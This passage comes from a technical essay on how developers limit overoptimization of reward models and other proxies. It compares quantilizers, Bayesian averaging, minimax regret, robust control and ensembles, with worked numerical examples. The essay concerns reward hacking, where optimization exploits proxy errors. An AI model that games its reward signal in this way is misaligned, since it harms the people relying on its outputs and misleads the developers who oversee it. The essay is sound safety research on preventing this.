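A developer who thinks the worst case is unlikely can assign it a probability and weight it accordingly, as the Bayesian rule requires. The developer doesn't need to add caution separately. If they suspect that very high scores are misleading, that suspicion lowers the expected value of the settings that optimize for them.

### The running example with probabilities

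Suppose the developer gives a probability p to the case where all the hidden harm lies in a thin slice of outputs at the very top of the proxy ranking, and believes that otherwise it has nothing to do with the score. A q-quantilizer causes an average harm of k/q if the harm is at the top and k if it is not, so

expected true value = 1 − q/2 − p·k/q − (1 − p)·k.

The last term does not depend on q. Setting the derivative of the rest to zero gives

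q = √(2pk).

With p = 1 this is the worst-case answer, so a developer who follows maximin makes the same choice as a Bayesian who is certain of the bad case. The table compares three settings for k = 0.08 and p = 1/4.

| Setting | True value if harm is unrelated to score | True value if harm is at the top | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.4 (worst-case choice) | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
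| q = 0.2 (Bayesian choice) | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| q = 0.1 | 0.87 | 0.15 | 0.69 |

The Bayesian gains 0.05 on average and accepts a worst case that is 0.10 lower.

Because q depends on the square root of p, moderate errors in p matter little. A developer who judged p four times too high or four times too low would choose the q = 0.4 or q = 0.1 row, and either choice gives up 0.05 of expected true value. Large errors can matter much more. The two engineers in the previous section, with k = 0.02, gave the concentrated case probabilities of one in two and one in ten thousand, so they would now choose q = 0.14 and q = 0.002. Choosing q = 0.002 when the probability is one in two gives an expected true value of about −4, while choosing q = 0.14 when it is one in ten thousand gives up about 0.07.

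The answer also depends on the harm being concentrated in a thin slice of outputs. Suppose k is still 0.08 and p is 1/4, but in the bad case the harm is spread over the top fifth of outputs. Those outputs then do an average harm of 0.4, and narrowing the search within the top fifth does not increase the expected harm. Taking the highest-scoring output yields 0.6 in the bad case and 0.92 otherwise, for an average of 0.84, which is higher than any quantilizer's average. A Bayesian holds back only if the expected harm keeps growing as the search narrows.

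A Bayesian who could choose any policy would re-rank the outputs by expected true value and take the top one instead of using a quantilizer. Here, someone who knew that the suspect slice was the top 0.1% would discard it and take the best remaining output, for an expected true value of about 0.94. The formula for q is for a developer who can adjust only q.

### The optimizer's curse

Re-ranking matters because the highest of several estimates tends to be too high, even when each estimate is unbiased. James Smith and Robert Winkler, decision analysts at Duke University, named this problem the optimizer's curse in 2006. In their example, which the online reference entry *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, an analyst evaluates three options that are all worth zero. The estimates are right on average, with errors that have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so an analyst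 who picks that option should expect its true value to fall short of the estimate by that much. With thirty options, the expected shortfall is about 2, according to the essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

The optimizer's curse is weaker when the options' true values differ, though not as weak as the 2006 paper reported. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, traced the discrepancy to an error in their simulation. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time and the average disappointment is 0.54 (originally reported as 0.22). At two standard deviations, the average disappointment is 0.21 (originally 0.05).

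Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior belief about how good the options are likely to be. If true values are normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation τ, and the errors are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, Bayes' rule gives

expected true value = m + [τ²/(τ² + σ²)] × (estimate − m).

Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls every estimate toward the mean. The revised estimate of the chosen option is right on average if m, τ and σ are right.

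Those three numbers can be estimated from the whole set of options, using what statisticians call a hierarchical model. Gelman (2026) notes in *The optimizer's curse* that Smith and Winkler used this approach, as did a similar article he co-wrote a year after theirs. In an example from a reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, one box is certain to contain 50 coins. Nine others have labels that are wrong by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die, and the highest label reads 60. All nine contain 45 coins, so choosing the box with the highest label is a mistake. A hierarchical estimate avoids this. The nine labels have a variance of about 71.5, and the dice alone would produce 66.5, so nearly all the variation is noise. The estimate for the box marked 60 therefore shrinks to about 49.4, just below the certain 50.

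The correction can fail if the beliefs behind it are wrong. For example, someone who assumed that the contents of the nine boxes varied as much as the errors on their labels would lower the 60 only halfway toward the average label, to about 54, and would still choose the wrong box.

### When the average gives a reason to stop

Shrinkage changed the choice of box because some labels were more reliable than others. If the error has the same spread for every output, shrinkage moves all the estimates by the same proportion and does not change their order. The developer then forecasts a lower true value but releases the same output.

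Such a developer has no reason to stop optimizing except the resources needed to draw more outputs. Suppose true value and error are independent and normal, each with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The best of 30 outputs has an average proxy score of 2.9 and an average true value of 1.4. For the best of 1,000, these averages are 4.6 and 2.3. The disappointment grows from about 1.4 to 2.3, but true value also grows.

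Stopping optimization early helps if very high scores increasingly reflect error. In *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, Thomas and Kwa (2023) modeled optimization as selection on the sum of true value and an independent error, and found that whether to stop early depends on how common extreme errors are. A developer can optimize at full strength if the errors are light-tailed, meaning that extremes are very rare, but strong optimization can lose the gains if they are heavy-tailed. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) also describes further optimization becoming useless and then harmful as the error's tail grows heavier relative to that of the true goal.

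Errors of uneven size can have this effect even if each is normally distributed. The *AISC team report* (2023), from the research program AI Safety Camp, drew a random standard deviation for each action's error. As the proxy increased, expected true value rose to a peak and then fell back toward the prior mean. A version with two kinds of output shows why. Suppose true value is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the proxy's error has a standard deviation of 0.5 for 95% of outputs and 5 for the other 5%.

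| Proxy score | Chance that the score is of the unreliable kind | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 1.52 |
| 3 | 26% | 1.80 |
| 4 | 84% | 0.65 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.22 |

A score of 5 nearly always results from a large error, so it is weak evidence of the output's true value. A Bayesian with these beliefs prefers an output that scores 3.

Independent errors can waste the benefits of optimization, but they can't make selection above a cutoff worse on average than imitation. An output with a higher true value needs a smaller favorable error to pass the cutoff, so it is at least as likely to get through. For average true value to fall below the reference policy's, as it can in the running example, the error has to depend on what the output is like. A comment on Thomas and Kwa's post gives the example of an expert who can usually judge research proposals well, but whose judgment would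 no longer track quality in the usual way if a proposal contained superhumanly clever manipulation. The commenter does not expect such errors to behave like independent noise. A developer who fitted a noise model to ordinary outputs and found light tails would have learned little about such errors.

### Armstrong's defense of maximizing the average

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has argued that some behavior that looks like overoptimization is correct given what the agent knows. In one of his examples, a robot can stand on a left square or a right square. It assigns a probability of 50.1% to a reward function that gives one point for each turn on the left, and 49.9% to one that gives a point for each turn on the right. It will never find out which is correct. The best policy is to go left and stay there forever, although this ignores a possibility that is almost as likely. Alternating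 would waste turns moving between the squares and gain nothing on average. Even a person who cared only about the right square would accept a policy of following the more likely reward function, if asked before learning which one that was.

That person would refuse if the right square were bound to be the one assigned the lower probability. Armstrong thinks this is often the case, because methods for learning rewards tend to favor simple functions and what people want is complicated. The true reward may also be harder to satisfy than its rivals, in which case an agent maximizing the average will put its effort into the rivals.

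Diminishing returns also change the robot's behavior. If each further turn on a square is worth slightly less than the last, and the robot discounts the future, it keeps returning to both squares. Armstrong suggests that people fear overoptimization partly because they know their own values have diminishing returns, so that a world with twice as much friendship and no fun would be worse than the original. The robot's choice also depends on the shape of the trade-off. If a third square gave a reward of 0.7 under the left-hand function and 0.5 under the right-hand one, its expected reward would be 0.60, and the robot would choose this compromise. If a square gave 1.5 and −0.1, its expected reward would be 0.70, and the robot would choose it instead, even though it would receive −0.1 if the right-hand function were the true one.

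Armstrong (2019), in *All I know is Goodhart*, asks what an agent should do if it knows only that its proxy differs from the true objective. If every possible error is as likely as its exact opposite, the errors cancel in the average and the agent maximizes the proxy. But people who worry about overoptimization also believe that maximizing the proxy would be worse than some default policy. For example, a factory's proxy might be the number of straight pieces of metal it makes, while its true goal is to make nails. The proxy could plausibly overvalue the metal pieces. Ruling out the opposite error, in which the owner wants the pieces even more than the proxy implies, breaks the symmetry, so the agent no longer simply maximizes the proxy.

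A developer who knows that overoptimization exists still doesn't know when to stop. One commenter objected that an agent told only that the proxy-maximizing policy is bad will find a different policy with nearly as high a score. Another gave an example in which true value is x + 2y, the proxy is x, and limited resources keep x and y from adding up to more than 20. The developer starts with x = 2 and y = 10, for a true value of 22. Raising x to 10 lifts true value to 30, but raising it to 20 leaves nothing for y, so true value falls to 20. The developer should not have raised x at all if the resources were fully used at the start, and should never stop if they were unlimited. Knowing that overoptimization exists isn't enough to tell which case applies.

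Armstrong argues most directly against worst-case rules in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021). He imagines a trillion trillion conditions that might be disastrous to violate, of which only one is. A rule that maximizes the minimum over all possibilities treats every condition as the dangerous one. If one condition has already failed, the rule may require sacrificing any amount of other value for a tiny chance of restoring it. An average takes the odds into account. Armstrong adds that any good argument for the minimum must identify some danger left out of the average, which the developer can then include at its proper weight.

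In the running example, with k = 0.08 and p = 1/4, a developer who thinks that harm in the concentrated case is four times as bad as its face value will choose q = 0.4, as under the worst-case rule. But the Bayesian form alone does little to determine q, because a developer can justify almost any q with some choice of p and some weighting of harm.

A comment on the post describes a case where averaging is harder. An opponent has hidden a few landmines along the possible routes and wants the vehicle to hit one. The chance that a route is mined depends on how likely the driver is to take it, so the driver needs game theory and perhaps a randomized route, and must again reason about the worst case. The example fits a proxy that people or other AI systems are trying to fool. It fits less well when the reward model's errors are fixed, because optimization may find those errors but nobody is placing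 them where it is likely to look.

### Demski's objections

Abram Demski, also an AI safety researcher, answered an earlier version of Armstrong's case in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019). Demski had once held that Bayesian reasoning cures the optimizer's curse but had come to doubt it. He asks why a weighted average of several almost-right objectives would be safe to optimize hard if a single one is dangerous. The average may be closer to the truth and withstand more optimization, but it is still an imperfect proxy.

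Demski also questions how much protection the true objective gets from being on the list. Because the optimizer weights each objective by its probability, it may accept the worst possible score on the true objective in return for large enough gains on the others. Demski's rough estimate is that the true objective needs a weight above one half to be sure of influencing the choice at all. A short calculation supports this. Suppose every candidate objective scores outcomes from 0 to 1, the true one has weight w, and some available outcome would score 1 on it. That outcome averages at least w, so the optimizer's choice must also average at least w, which requires a score of at least 2 − 1/w on the true objective. This minimum is two-thirds for w = 0.75 and zero for w = 0.5. With w = 0.4, an outcome that scores 0 on the true objective and 1 on all the others averages 0.60, and beats an outcome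 that scores 0.59 on every candidate.

Armstrong replied that this assumes values are roughly linear in resources. If the true objective assigns a steep loss to destroying something essential, that loss weighs heavily in the average even at a low probability. In the example with w = 0.4, scoring the bad outcome −10 instead of 0 would rule it out. Demski agreed that some further assumption was needed, but proposed a different one, that candidates with substantial weight should agree on a good deal because they were all learned from the same data. It should then be hard to satisfy some while completely failing others. Demski judged this not quite enough. The assumption is weakest under strong optimization, where a developer most needs it, because strong optimization leads away from the ordinary outputs that the shared data mostly describe.

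David Manheim, who has written on the varieties of Goodhart's law, defended mixtures for cases where the proxy is a symptom of the goal, not a cause of it. An AI that equated human happiness with endorphins might fill the world with drugged rats. If half the weight goes to a different sign of happiness, real happiness scores well on both measures, while the drugged rats score well on only one. Demski answered that uncertainty does not generally favor outcomes that satisfy every candidate goal. An AI split evenly between paperclips and staples as its goal will gamble on one of them unless it can efficiently make an object that serves as both.

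The remaining objections concern the probabilities. Bayesian estimates are free of predictable disappointment only according to the prior that produced them. To avoid it in practice, they must be calibrated, meaning that no one could improve them by systematically raising or lowering them. Bayesian learning guarantees calibration only under certain assumptions, usually realizability, which means that one of the hypotheses is true. Armstrong accepted this point. His program defines human preferences as the output of a specified procedure, so the hypotheses include the right answer by construction, and he acknowledged that there must be an enormous number of them. Demski preferred methods that work even if none of the hypotheses is true. Calibration is also limited by experience. A developer who has checked forecasts against careful ratings for the best of 10 outputs has almost no experience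 with the best of 10,000.

The *AISC team report* combines the two positions. If an agent's beliefs capture everything it has reason to think about its goals, it can do no better than maximize expected value, and its choices turn out as well on average as it predicted. In practice, the agent has only an estimate of those beliefs, so the average it maximizes is a proxy for the one it should use, and Goodhart's law applies to that proxy. The team doubts that giving the agent beliefs about its beliefs would help, because any improvement would only mean that the original beliefs had been estimated badly.

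### Values that every candidate omits

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth examines what happens when the proxy leaves something out altogether. Neth starts from a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which the world has several features, all of them good, and limited resources to support them. The proxy counts only some of these features. As the proxy approaches its maximum, every omitted feature falls to its lowest possible level, because any resource still supporting it could be used to raise a counted feature.

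Whether maximizing the proxy makes the world worse depends on where the world starts. In Neth's example, true value is x + y, the proxy is x, and resources limit the world to states where 2ˣ + 2ʸ is at most 20. The best state has x and y both at about 3.32, for a true value of 6.64. Maximizing x alone gives x = 4.25 and y = 0, for a true value of 4.25. That is worse than starting at (3, 3), where true value is 6, but slightly better than starting at (2, 2), where it is 4. Neth therefore replaces the original paper's technical condition with one called Actual Balance, which holds if some omitted feature is above its minimum today and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. Under this condition, maximizing the proxy eventually does worse than leaving things alone.

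Neth mostly sets uncertainty aside, but the result also applies to a Bayesian average. If none of the candidate objectives includes y, their average won't either, however they are weighted. Armstrong concedes that an AI whose target is some function of economic output and human survival will not care about happiness under any weighting of the two. Neth describes a dilemma for applied decision theory in which people should not maximize the narrow objectives they can write down, and cannot write down objectives broad enough to be safe. However, the theorem concerns the end of the process and gives no rate of decline, so a developer cannot use it to calculate when to stop.

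Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) prove in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that, under some conditions, even a proxy that depends on every attribute people care about can lead to catastrophe when optimized without limit. Their simplest example is a railway junction with four possible settings, which people value at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and, for a crash, 0. A training process that permits one error in four states could produce an agent that values the three safe settings correctly but the crash at 1. Cross and colleagues conclude that their results favor designs that limit optimization, such as quantilizers, over relying on training alone.

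The theorems show only that such an agent can exist, but a Bayesian will also want to know how likely it is. If the single error fell on a random setting and gave it a random value between 0 and 1, the agent would prefer the crash one time in forty. The risk grows with the number of states. If a million states had random errors in 1% of them, about a thousand would receive a mistaken value above 0.9, and a strong optimizer would probably choose one of those.

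### Repairing the prior

A developer who can name the missing value can repair the prior by giving that value some weight. In Neth's example, suppose the agent maximizes x + py, where p is the probability that y matters. If y does matter, the results are as follows.

| Probability given to y | x | y | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% or less | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |
| 10% | 4.18 | 0.86 | 5.05 |
| 25% | 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
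| 50% | 3.74 | 2.74 | 6.47 |
| 100% | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |

Giving the true objective a token probability of 5% does no good. At 25%, a world that began at (3, 3) ends up exactly as well off as before, and at 50% it achieves most of the possible gain. The true objective does better here than Demski's bound guarantees, because each further unit of x takes more resources than the last, which makes it worthwhile for the agent to leave some for y.

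A value that nobody has thought of is harder to allow for. The running example suggests one way. Its thin slice is a hypothesis about where harm might lie that doesn't specify what the harm is. A developer can likewise assign a probability to something unknown going wrong at the top of the ranking, and derive a setting from it. Some methods also subtract a penalty where the developer's beliefs are most uncertain. Both approaches substitute a number for the missing description, and the developer can't learn the right number from ratings of ordinary outputs.

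The developer can also treat ordinary behavior as evidence. Marklund and colleagues prove that a very capable agent can do worse than one acting at random, even when it maximizes the average true reward given everything the designer has communicated. This can happen because the designer fixes the average before the agent learns how its environment works. In their model, untrained behavior tends to lead to acceptable outcomes, so learning which outcomes follow from it would give the agent evidence about which outcomes are good. The fixed objective can't take that evidence into account. The theorem is consistent with Bayesian choice, because an agent that updated correctly on the evidence could expect to do at least as well as the default, which it could always choose.

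Marklund and colleagues therefore suggest updating the objective while the system runs, by asking the designer about doubtful outcomes, getting feedback on the system's behavior, and learning from the environment. They leave open whether this would avert catastrophe. Neth considers a simpler version called "chill optimization," which means optimizing the proxy until things get worse, then stopping to look for a better one. This requires only a sense of whether true value is rising or falling, but we may lack even that if the harm is delayed, could have another cause, or affects something nobody is watching.

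## Rules between the worst case and the average

A developer may have some idea of how likely a bad case is without fully trusting the number. Someone who thinks harm at the top of the ranking is "unlikely, perhaps one in four" knows more than a worst-case rule uses and less than a Bayesian rule assumes. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for this situation. In the formulas below, V(q, s) is the average true value of setting q if case s holds. The running example still has two cases, one where the hidden harm is at the top of the proxy ranking and one where it is unrelated to the score.

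| Rule | The developer chooses the q that | The developer supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret (Savage, 1951) | minimizes the largest value, over cases s, of V*(s) − V(q, s), where V*(s) is the best that any setting achieves in case s | A list of cases |
| Hurwicz's weighting (1951) | maximizes α × (lowest V) + (1 − α) × (highest V) | A list of cases and a weight α between 0 and 1 |
| Maxmin over a set of priors (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1989) | maximizes the lowest expected V under any probability distribution in the set Π | The set Π |
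| Quantile maximization (Rostek, 2010) | maximizes the smallest z for which the probability that V ≤ z is at least τ | One probability distribution and a number τ between 0 and 1 |

### Minimax regret

Regret is the shortfall from the best setting in hindsight. If the harm in the running example is unrelated to the score, the best a developer can do is push q toward zero, for a true value of 1 − k. Someone who chose q instead has lost q/2. If the harm is at the top, the best setting is the worst-case solution, worth 1 − √(2k), and the regret is q/2 + k/q − √(2k). Lowering q from the worst-case setting shrinks the first regret and increases the second, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal. That happens when k/q = √(2k), which gives

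q = √(k/2).

This is half the worst-case q for any k. At k = 0.08 it is 0.2, and the regret is 0.10 whether or not the harm is at the top. The worst-case choice of 0.4 has no regret if the harm is at the top, but 0.20 if it is not. A developer using best-of-n would move in the same direction, from 3 draws to 6.

The developer only needs an upper limit on k. If k could be anything from 0 to 0.08, the answer is still 0.2, because the regret is always largest at one end of the range.

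A Bayesian who gives the bad case a probability of p = 1/4 also chooses 0.2. The best value in hindsight does not depend on q, so maximizing expected true value also minimizes expected regret. The smallest expected regret the Bayesian can achieve is √(2k) × (√p − p). This is zero when p is 0 or 1, since the Bayesian then knows which case holds, and it is largest at p = 1/4 for every k. An opponent who chose p to maximize regret would therefore choose 1/4, and the minimax-regret setting is the best reply.

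A developer who uses minimax regret instead of naming a probability therefore chooses q = 0.2, as if the probability were one in four. That setting would be far too cautious for someone with good reason to put the probability at one in a hundred, who would choose 0.04, and reckless for someone who put it at three in four, who would choose 0.35.

Under minimax regret, adding an option nobody would choose can also change the decision, which decision theorists have long counted against the rule. Suppose k = 0.08 and a developer can use only q = 0.4 or q = 0.18. Their largest regrets are 0.11 and 0.13 respectively, so the developer picks 0.4. Now add q = 0.01, which has a true value of about −7 if the harm is at the top. Nobody following the rule would pick it, but it does well if the harm is unrelated to the score, which raises the best achievable value against which regret is measured in that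 case. The largest regret for q = 0.4 rises to 0.195, while that for q = 0.18 stays at 0.13, so the developer switches to 0.18. A team that uses the rule should therefore decide which settings are actually available before calculating regrets.

### A weight, a set of priors or a quantile

Under Hurwicz's rule, a developer averages the worst and best outcomes with a weight α on the worst. When there are only two cases, α has the same effect as the probability p, so q = √(2αk), or 0.28 for α = 1/2 and k = 0.08. But α expresses how cautious the developer is, and evidence does not change it. If new evidence lowered the probability of the bad case from one in two to one in ten thousand, a Bayesian would move from 0.28 to 0.004, while a developer using Hurwicz's rule would stay at 0.28. Rostek notes that the rule ignores everything a person believes except which outcomes are possible.

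A developer who can give a range for p can treat it as a set of priors and choose the setting whose lowest expected true value across the set is highest. Suppose the range is from one in ten to four in ten. A higher p lowers the expected true value of every setting, so only the top of the range matters, and the developer chooses q = 0.25. For the two engineers who put the probability at one in two and one in ten thousand, with k = 0.02, the same rule gives q = 0.14, the more pessimistic engineer's preferred setting. If they instead applied minimax regret to their own expectations, they would agree on about 0.07, and each would expect to lose 0.034 compared with their preferred setting. In this example, a group that plans for the lowest expectation among its members always defers to its most pessimistic member, whether or not that member has the best evidence.

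The reasoning behind sets of priors begins with the independence axiom of expected utility, which holds that someone who prefers one gamble to another should still prefer it after both are mixed with the same third gamble. Hansen and Sargent explain in *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification* that Gilboa and Schmeidler kept this axiom only for third gambles whose odds are the same in every case, and added another axiom that allows someone who is indifferent between two gambles to prefer a mixture of them.

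For example, suppose one of two reward models is sound, with a value of 1, and the other is worthless, with a value of 0. The developer knows only that each has between a 30% and a 70% chance of being the sound one. Using either model alone has a worst expected value of 0.3. Tossing a coin to choose the model for each answer has an expected value of 0.5, whichever model is sound. A Bayesian who thought the two equally likely to be sound would see no advantage in the coin, but a developer who doesn't trust any single estimate of the odds would.

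A set with one distribution gives the Bayesian rule, and the set of all distributions gives the worst-case rule. The size of the set, which someone has to choose, therefore determines how cautious the developer is.

Quantile maximization uses a single distribution but depends on only one point in it. In the running example with p = 1/4, it offers no compromise between the two cases. If τ is 0.25 or less, the quantile is the true value in the bad case, and the developer chooses q = 0.4. If τ is higher, the quantile is the value in the good case, and the developer pushes q toward zero.

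The rule behaves more smoothly when the uncertainty is about the size of the harm. Suppose the developer is sure that the harm is at the top, thinks k is as likely to be above 0.02 as below it, and sees a 10% chance that k exceeds 0.08. With τ = 0.5, the developer plans for k = 0.02 and chooses q = 0.2. With τ = 0.1, the developer plans for k = 0.08 and chooses q = 0.4.

Neither choice depends on how far k might be above 0.08. Rostek considers this a strength when extreme outcomes are fairly common, since a few of them can dominate an average, but advises against the rule when the spread of outcomes matters. This insensitivity is a serious fault for a developer worried about a rare catastrophe, because at τ = 0.1 the rule treats a 5% chance that k is 100 the same as a 5% chance that k is 0.1.

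### Robust control

A developer using a set of priors has to choose a sharp cutoff, for example by treating a probability of 0.40 as possible and 0.41 as impossible. Robust control replaces the cutoff with a gradual penalty on less plausible probabilities. Engineers developed it for controllers that must work even when the model of the machine is slightly wrong, and the economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought it into decision theory.

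Let P be the developer's belief about the true value r of some option. An imaginary opponent may replace P with any other belief Q, but has to pay η for each nat of KL divergence between them. The developer scores the option by its expected value after the opponent has done the most damage it can afford, with the payment added back:

score = minimum over Q of [E_Q(r) + η × KL(Q ‖ P)] = −η log E_P[exp(−r/η)].

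The opponent's best choice of Q multiplies the probability of each value r by e^(−r/η) and rescales, which makes bad outcomes more likely. If P is normal with mean m and standard deviation σ, then Q has the same spread and a mean that is lower by σ²/η. The opponent's payment comes to half that amount, so

score = m − σ²/(2η).

Suppose a developer has to choose between a safe response, with a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and a risky one, with a mean of 1.3 and a standard deviation of 1.0. Their scores are 1.0 − 0.02/η and 1.3 − 0.5/η, where η is the penalty on distorting the stated beliefs. The scores are equal at η = 1.6. The risky response scores higher above that value, because a large penalty means the developer largely trusts the stated beliefs, and the safe response scores higher below it. At η = 1, for instance, the safe response scores 0.98 and the risky one scores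 0.80.

In the running example, the opponent distorts p. With k = 0.08, η = 0.2 and a stated probability of 0.25, the developer acts as if the bad case had a probability of 0.48 and chooses q = 0.28. A very large η gives the Bayesian choice of 0.2, and a very small η gives the worst-case choice of 0.4.

Instead of penalizing each nat of distortion, the developer can give the opponent a fixed KL budget to use freely. QuantEcon's *Doubts or Variability?*, a lecture in an open-source economics course, shows that the two rules produce the same distortion for any one plan if the penalty rate is set to match the budget. They can still rank options differently. With a budget of c nats, the worst mean for a normal belief is m − σ√(2c), so the reduction grows with the standard deviation instead of the variance. The choice between the two responses switches at a budget of about 0.07 nats for each.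 Under the penalty, the choice switches at a rate of 1.6, where the opponent uses about 0.2 nats on the risky response and less than 0.01 on the safe one. A penalty therefore counts more heavily against the most uncertain estimates than a budget does.

Hansen and Sargent distinguish doubt about which of several models is right from doubt about whether any of them is. A developer who is unsure whether the harm is among the highest scores or unrelated to the score has the first kind, while one who suspects that it follows some other pattern has the second. They extend the framework so that a decision maker can guard against both.

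However, the KL penalty limits which errors the opponent can exploit. The penalty is infinite for moving any probability onto an outcome that P rules out, so robust control offers no protection from a harm that the developer considers impossible. But outcomes that P makes merely improbable can dominate the decision. Suppose η = 1 and an otherwise neutral option has a one-in-a-million chance of a harm of 20. The expected loss is only 0.00002. But the opponent can make the harm certain for a penalty of just 13.8, the natural logarithm of a million, so the score is about −20 + 13.8 = −6.2. A developer using the exact formula therefore needs to have thought carefully about tiny probabilities, which are the ones people estimate worst.

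### Robust control for reward models

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to reward models. The proposed reward model gives each response a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single score, and training uses the robust score of that distribution. For normal distributions, this again means subtracting a multiple of the variance.

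They set the opponent's coefficient η equal to the KL coefficient β, which fixes the penalty at σ²/(2β) and leaves no extra parameter to tune. They acknowledge that the two coefficients "play distinct roles and need not coincide". The coefficient β limits how far the trained model moves from the reference policy, while η determines how much the developer distrusts the reward estimates.

If η equals β, a developer who raises β to keep the model closer to the reference policy also becomes less pessimistic about uncertain rewards, and so cannot be cautious in both ways at once. A small β has the reverse effect. With β = 0.1, the risky response above would lose 5 points and score −3.7. Hahami and colleagues suggest η = cβ as a more general form, but then the developer has to choose c. Their paper contains no experiments, so it provides no evidence on how well the default works.

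They also derive a version with the sign of the variance term reversed. A common way of recasting this kind of training as Bayesian inference gives a score of m + σ²/(2β), which rises with the reward model's uncertainty about a response. An optimizer using that score would favor the responses where the proxy is most likely to be wrong.

### Setting η by what the data could reveal

Economists faced a similar problem in choosing η. To explain the returns on stocks and bonds, some models had to assume that people were extremely averse to risk, with a coefficient of 50 or more. Nobody had found such values in choices of insurance deductibles. In *Doubts or Variability?*, Barillas, Hansen and Sargent (2009) reinterpreted the coefficient as a measure of doubt about the model of the economy. They then asked how much doubt would be reasonable, given how hard it would be to tell the trusted model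 from the opponent's distorted one.

The measure they used is the detection-error probability. Imagine a statistician with T observations who uses a likelihood-ratio test to decide whether the data came from P or from Q. The detection-error probability is the average chance of picking the wrong one. If it is close to one half, the data could not rule out the distortion, and guarding against it is reasonable. If it is close to zero, the data would almost certainly have exposed the distortion already. For normal beliefs whose means differ by w standard deviations, QuantEcon gives the formula

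detection-error probability = Φ(−w√T/2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Under robust control w equals σ/η, so choosing an acceptable error probability fixes η.

Suppose the figures for the risky response describe a class of responses whose true values have a mean of 1.3 and a standard deviation of 1.0. The developer has careful ratings of some of them and wants to guard against distortions up to the point where the test would err one time in ten. With 16 ratings, η is 1.56 and the developer picks the safe response. With 17 ratings, η is 1.61 and the developer picks the risky one. With 100 ratings, η is 3.9. Because η rises with the square root of the number of ratings, the developer becomes less cautious as it collects more of them.

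This method also helps a developer carry a level of caution from one task to another. In QuantEcon's calculations, a detection-error probability of 5% corresponds to a risk-aversion coefficient of 44 under one model of consumption growth and 215 under another. Copying the coefficient between the two models would greatly change the degree of doubt. For the same reason, a developer should not copy η from one product to the next, but could reasonably keep the detection-error probability the same. *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics* (Hansen and Sargent, 2010) also uses detection-error probabilities to decide how much robustness is plausible.

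However, the sample limits this calculation, as it limits the calibration of a Bayesian estimate. A developer with thousands of ratings of ordinary outputs would compute a large η and take that as a reason to trust the proxy even on rare, high-scoring outputs that nobody had tested.

### Ensembles of reward models

To use any of these rules, a developer needs some description of how the proxy might be wrong. Developers usually get one by training several reward models, called an ensemble, and treating their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. Coste and colleagues introduced three ways of combining the models' scores, and Hahami and colleagues show that each corresponds to a case of robust control. Taking the average corresponds to a very large η, taking the minimum corresponds to a very small η, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average corresponds to normally distributed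 beliefs.

Suppose five reward models score one response at 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, and a second, on which they disagree more, at 1.6, 1.6, 1.5, 1.5 and 0.3. The averages are 1.0 and 1.3, so averaging ranks the second response higher. The minimums are 0.9 and 0.3, so taking the minimum ranks the first higher. With the variance penalty, the second response ranks higher if η is above about 0.52.

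Small ensembles give poor estimates of uncertainty. For normally distributed scores, the typical error in an estimated variance is about 32% with twenty models and 71% with five. Coste and colleagues used between three and ten. The spread among members may also not match their actual errors. Hahami and colleagues point out that standard training turns a rater's 51% preference and a 99% preference into the same label, which doesn't record how sure the rater was.

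Training many full-sized reward models takes a lot of compute, so researchers have looked for ensembles that need less. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews several. One design adds several small output layers to a single shared network. Another gives each member its own low-rank adapters, which are small trainable additions to a fixed network. In a direct comparison, the adapters were more effective against overoptimization. Other researchers average the members' parameters to produce one model.

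Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, take the minimum over language models instead of reward models. They start from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. They split the comparisons into parts and train a set of adapters on each, producing one model per part. They then give every response a probability based on the lowest one any of these models assigns it, so a response that only one model favors rarely appears.

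In the experiments, ordinary DPO improved for a few passes through the data and then got much worse. The ensemble improved and leveled off once L reached 2 or 3, depending on the model. At its best point, the ensemble beat the starting model in 76.1% of comparisons for a Llama model and 87.2% for a Mistral model. The rates were 70.7% and 82.8% for a method that penalizes chi-squared divergence, and 69.7% and 72.4% for one that adds imitation of the preferred answers to DPO.

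The comparison somewhat disadvantaged the rival methods, whose guarantees assume that the training responses came from a known model. Barla and colleagues used responses from many models, some of them proprietary, and report that the gap narrows when the responses come from the reference policy. The win rates are themselves a proxy for quality, because they come from AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark judged by another language model.

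Barla and colleagues also recommend choosing the smallest L that makes the ensemble's minimum reliably pessimistic. Each further member leaves less data for the others, and raising L too far lowered performance in two of the models. But their theorem requires far more members than they used. For ten prompts with ten possible responses each and 95% confidence, it requires 35. The leveling-off with two or three members is encouraging, but the theorem does not explain it.

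### Errors that every member shares

Averaging lets different errors cancel. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if a proxy is close to the true reward on average over the starting model's outputs, the gains from optimizing the proxy carry over to the true reward. It uses this result to derive how quickly averaging over an ensemble helps. The benefit depends on the average approaching the true reward, which it will not do if the ensemble's members make the same mistakes.

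Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much shared error remains. Suppose J judges have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ. The error in their average score then has variance

σ² × [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J].

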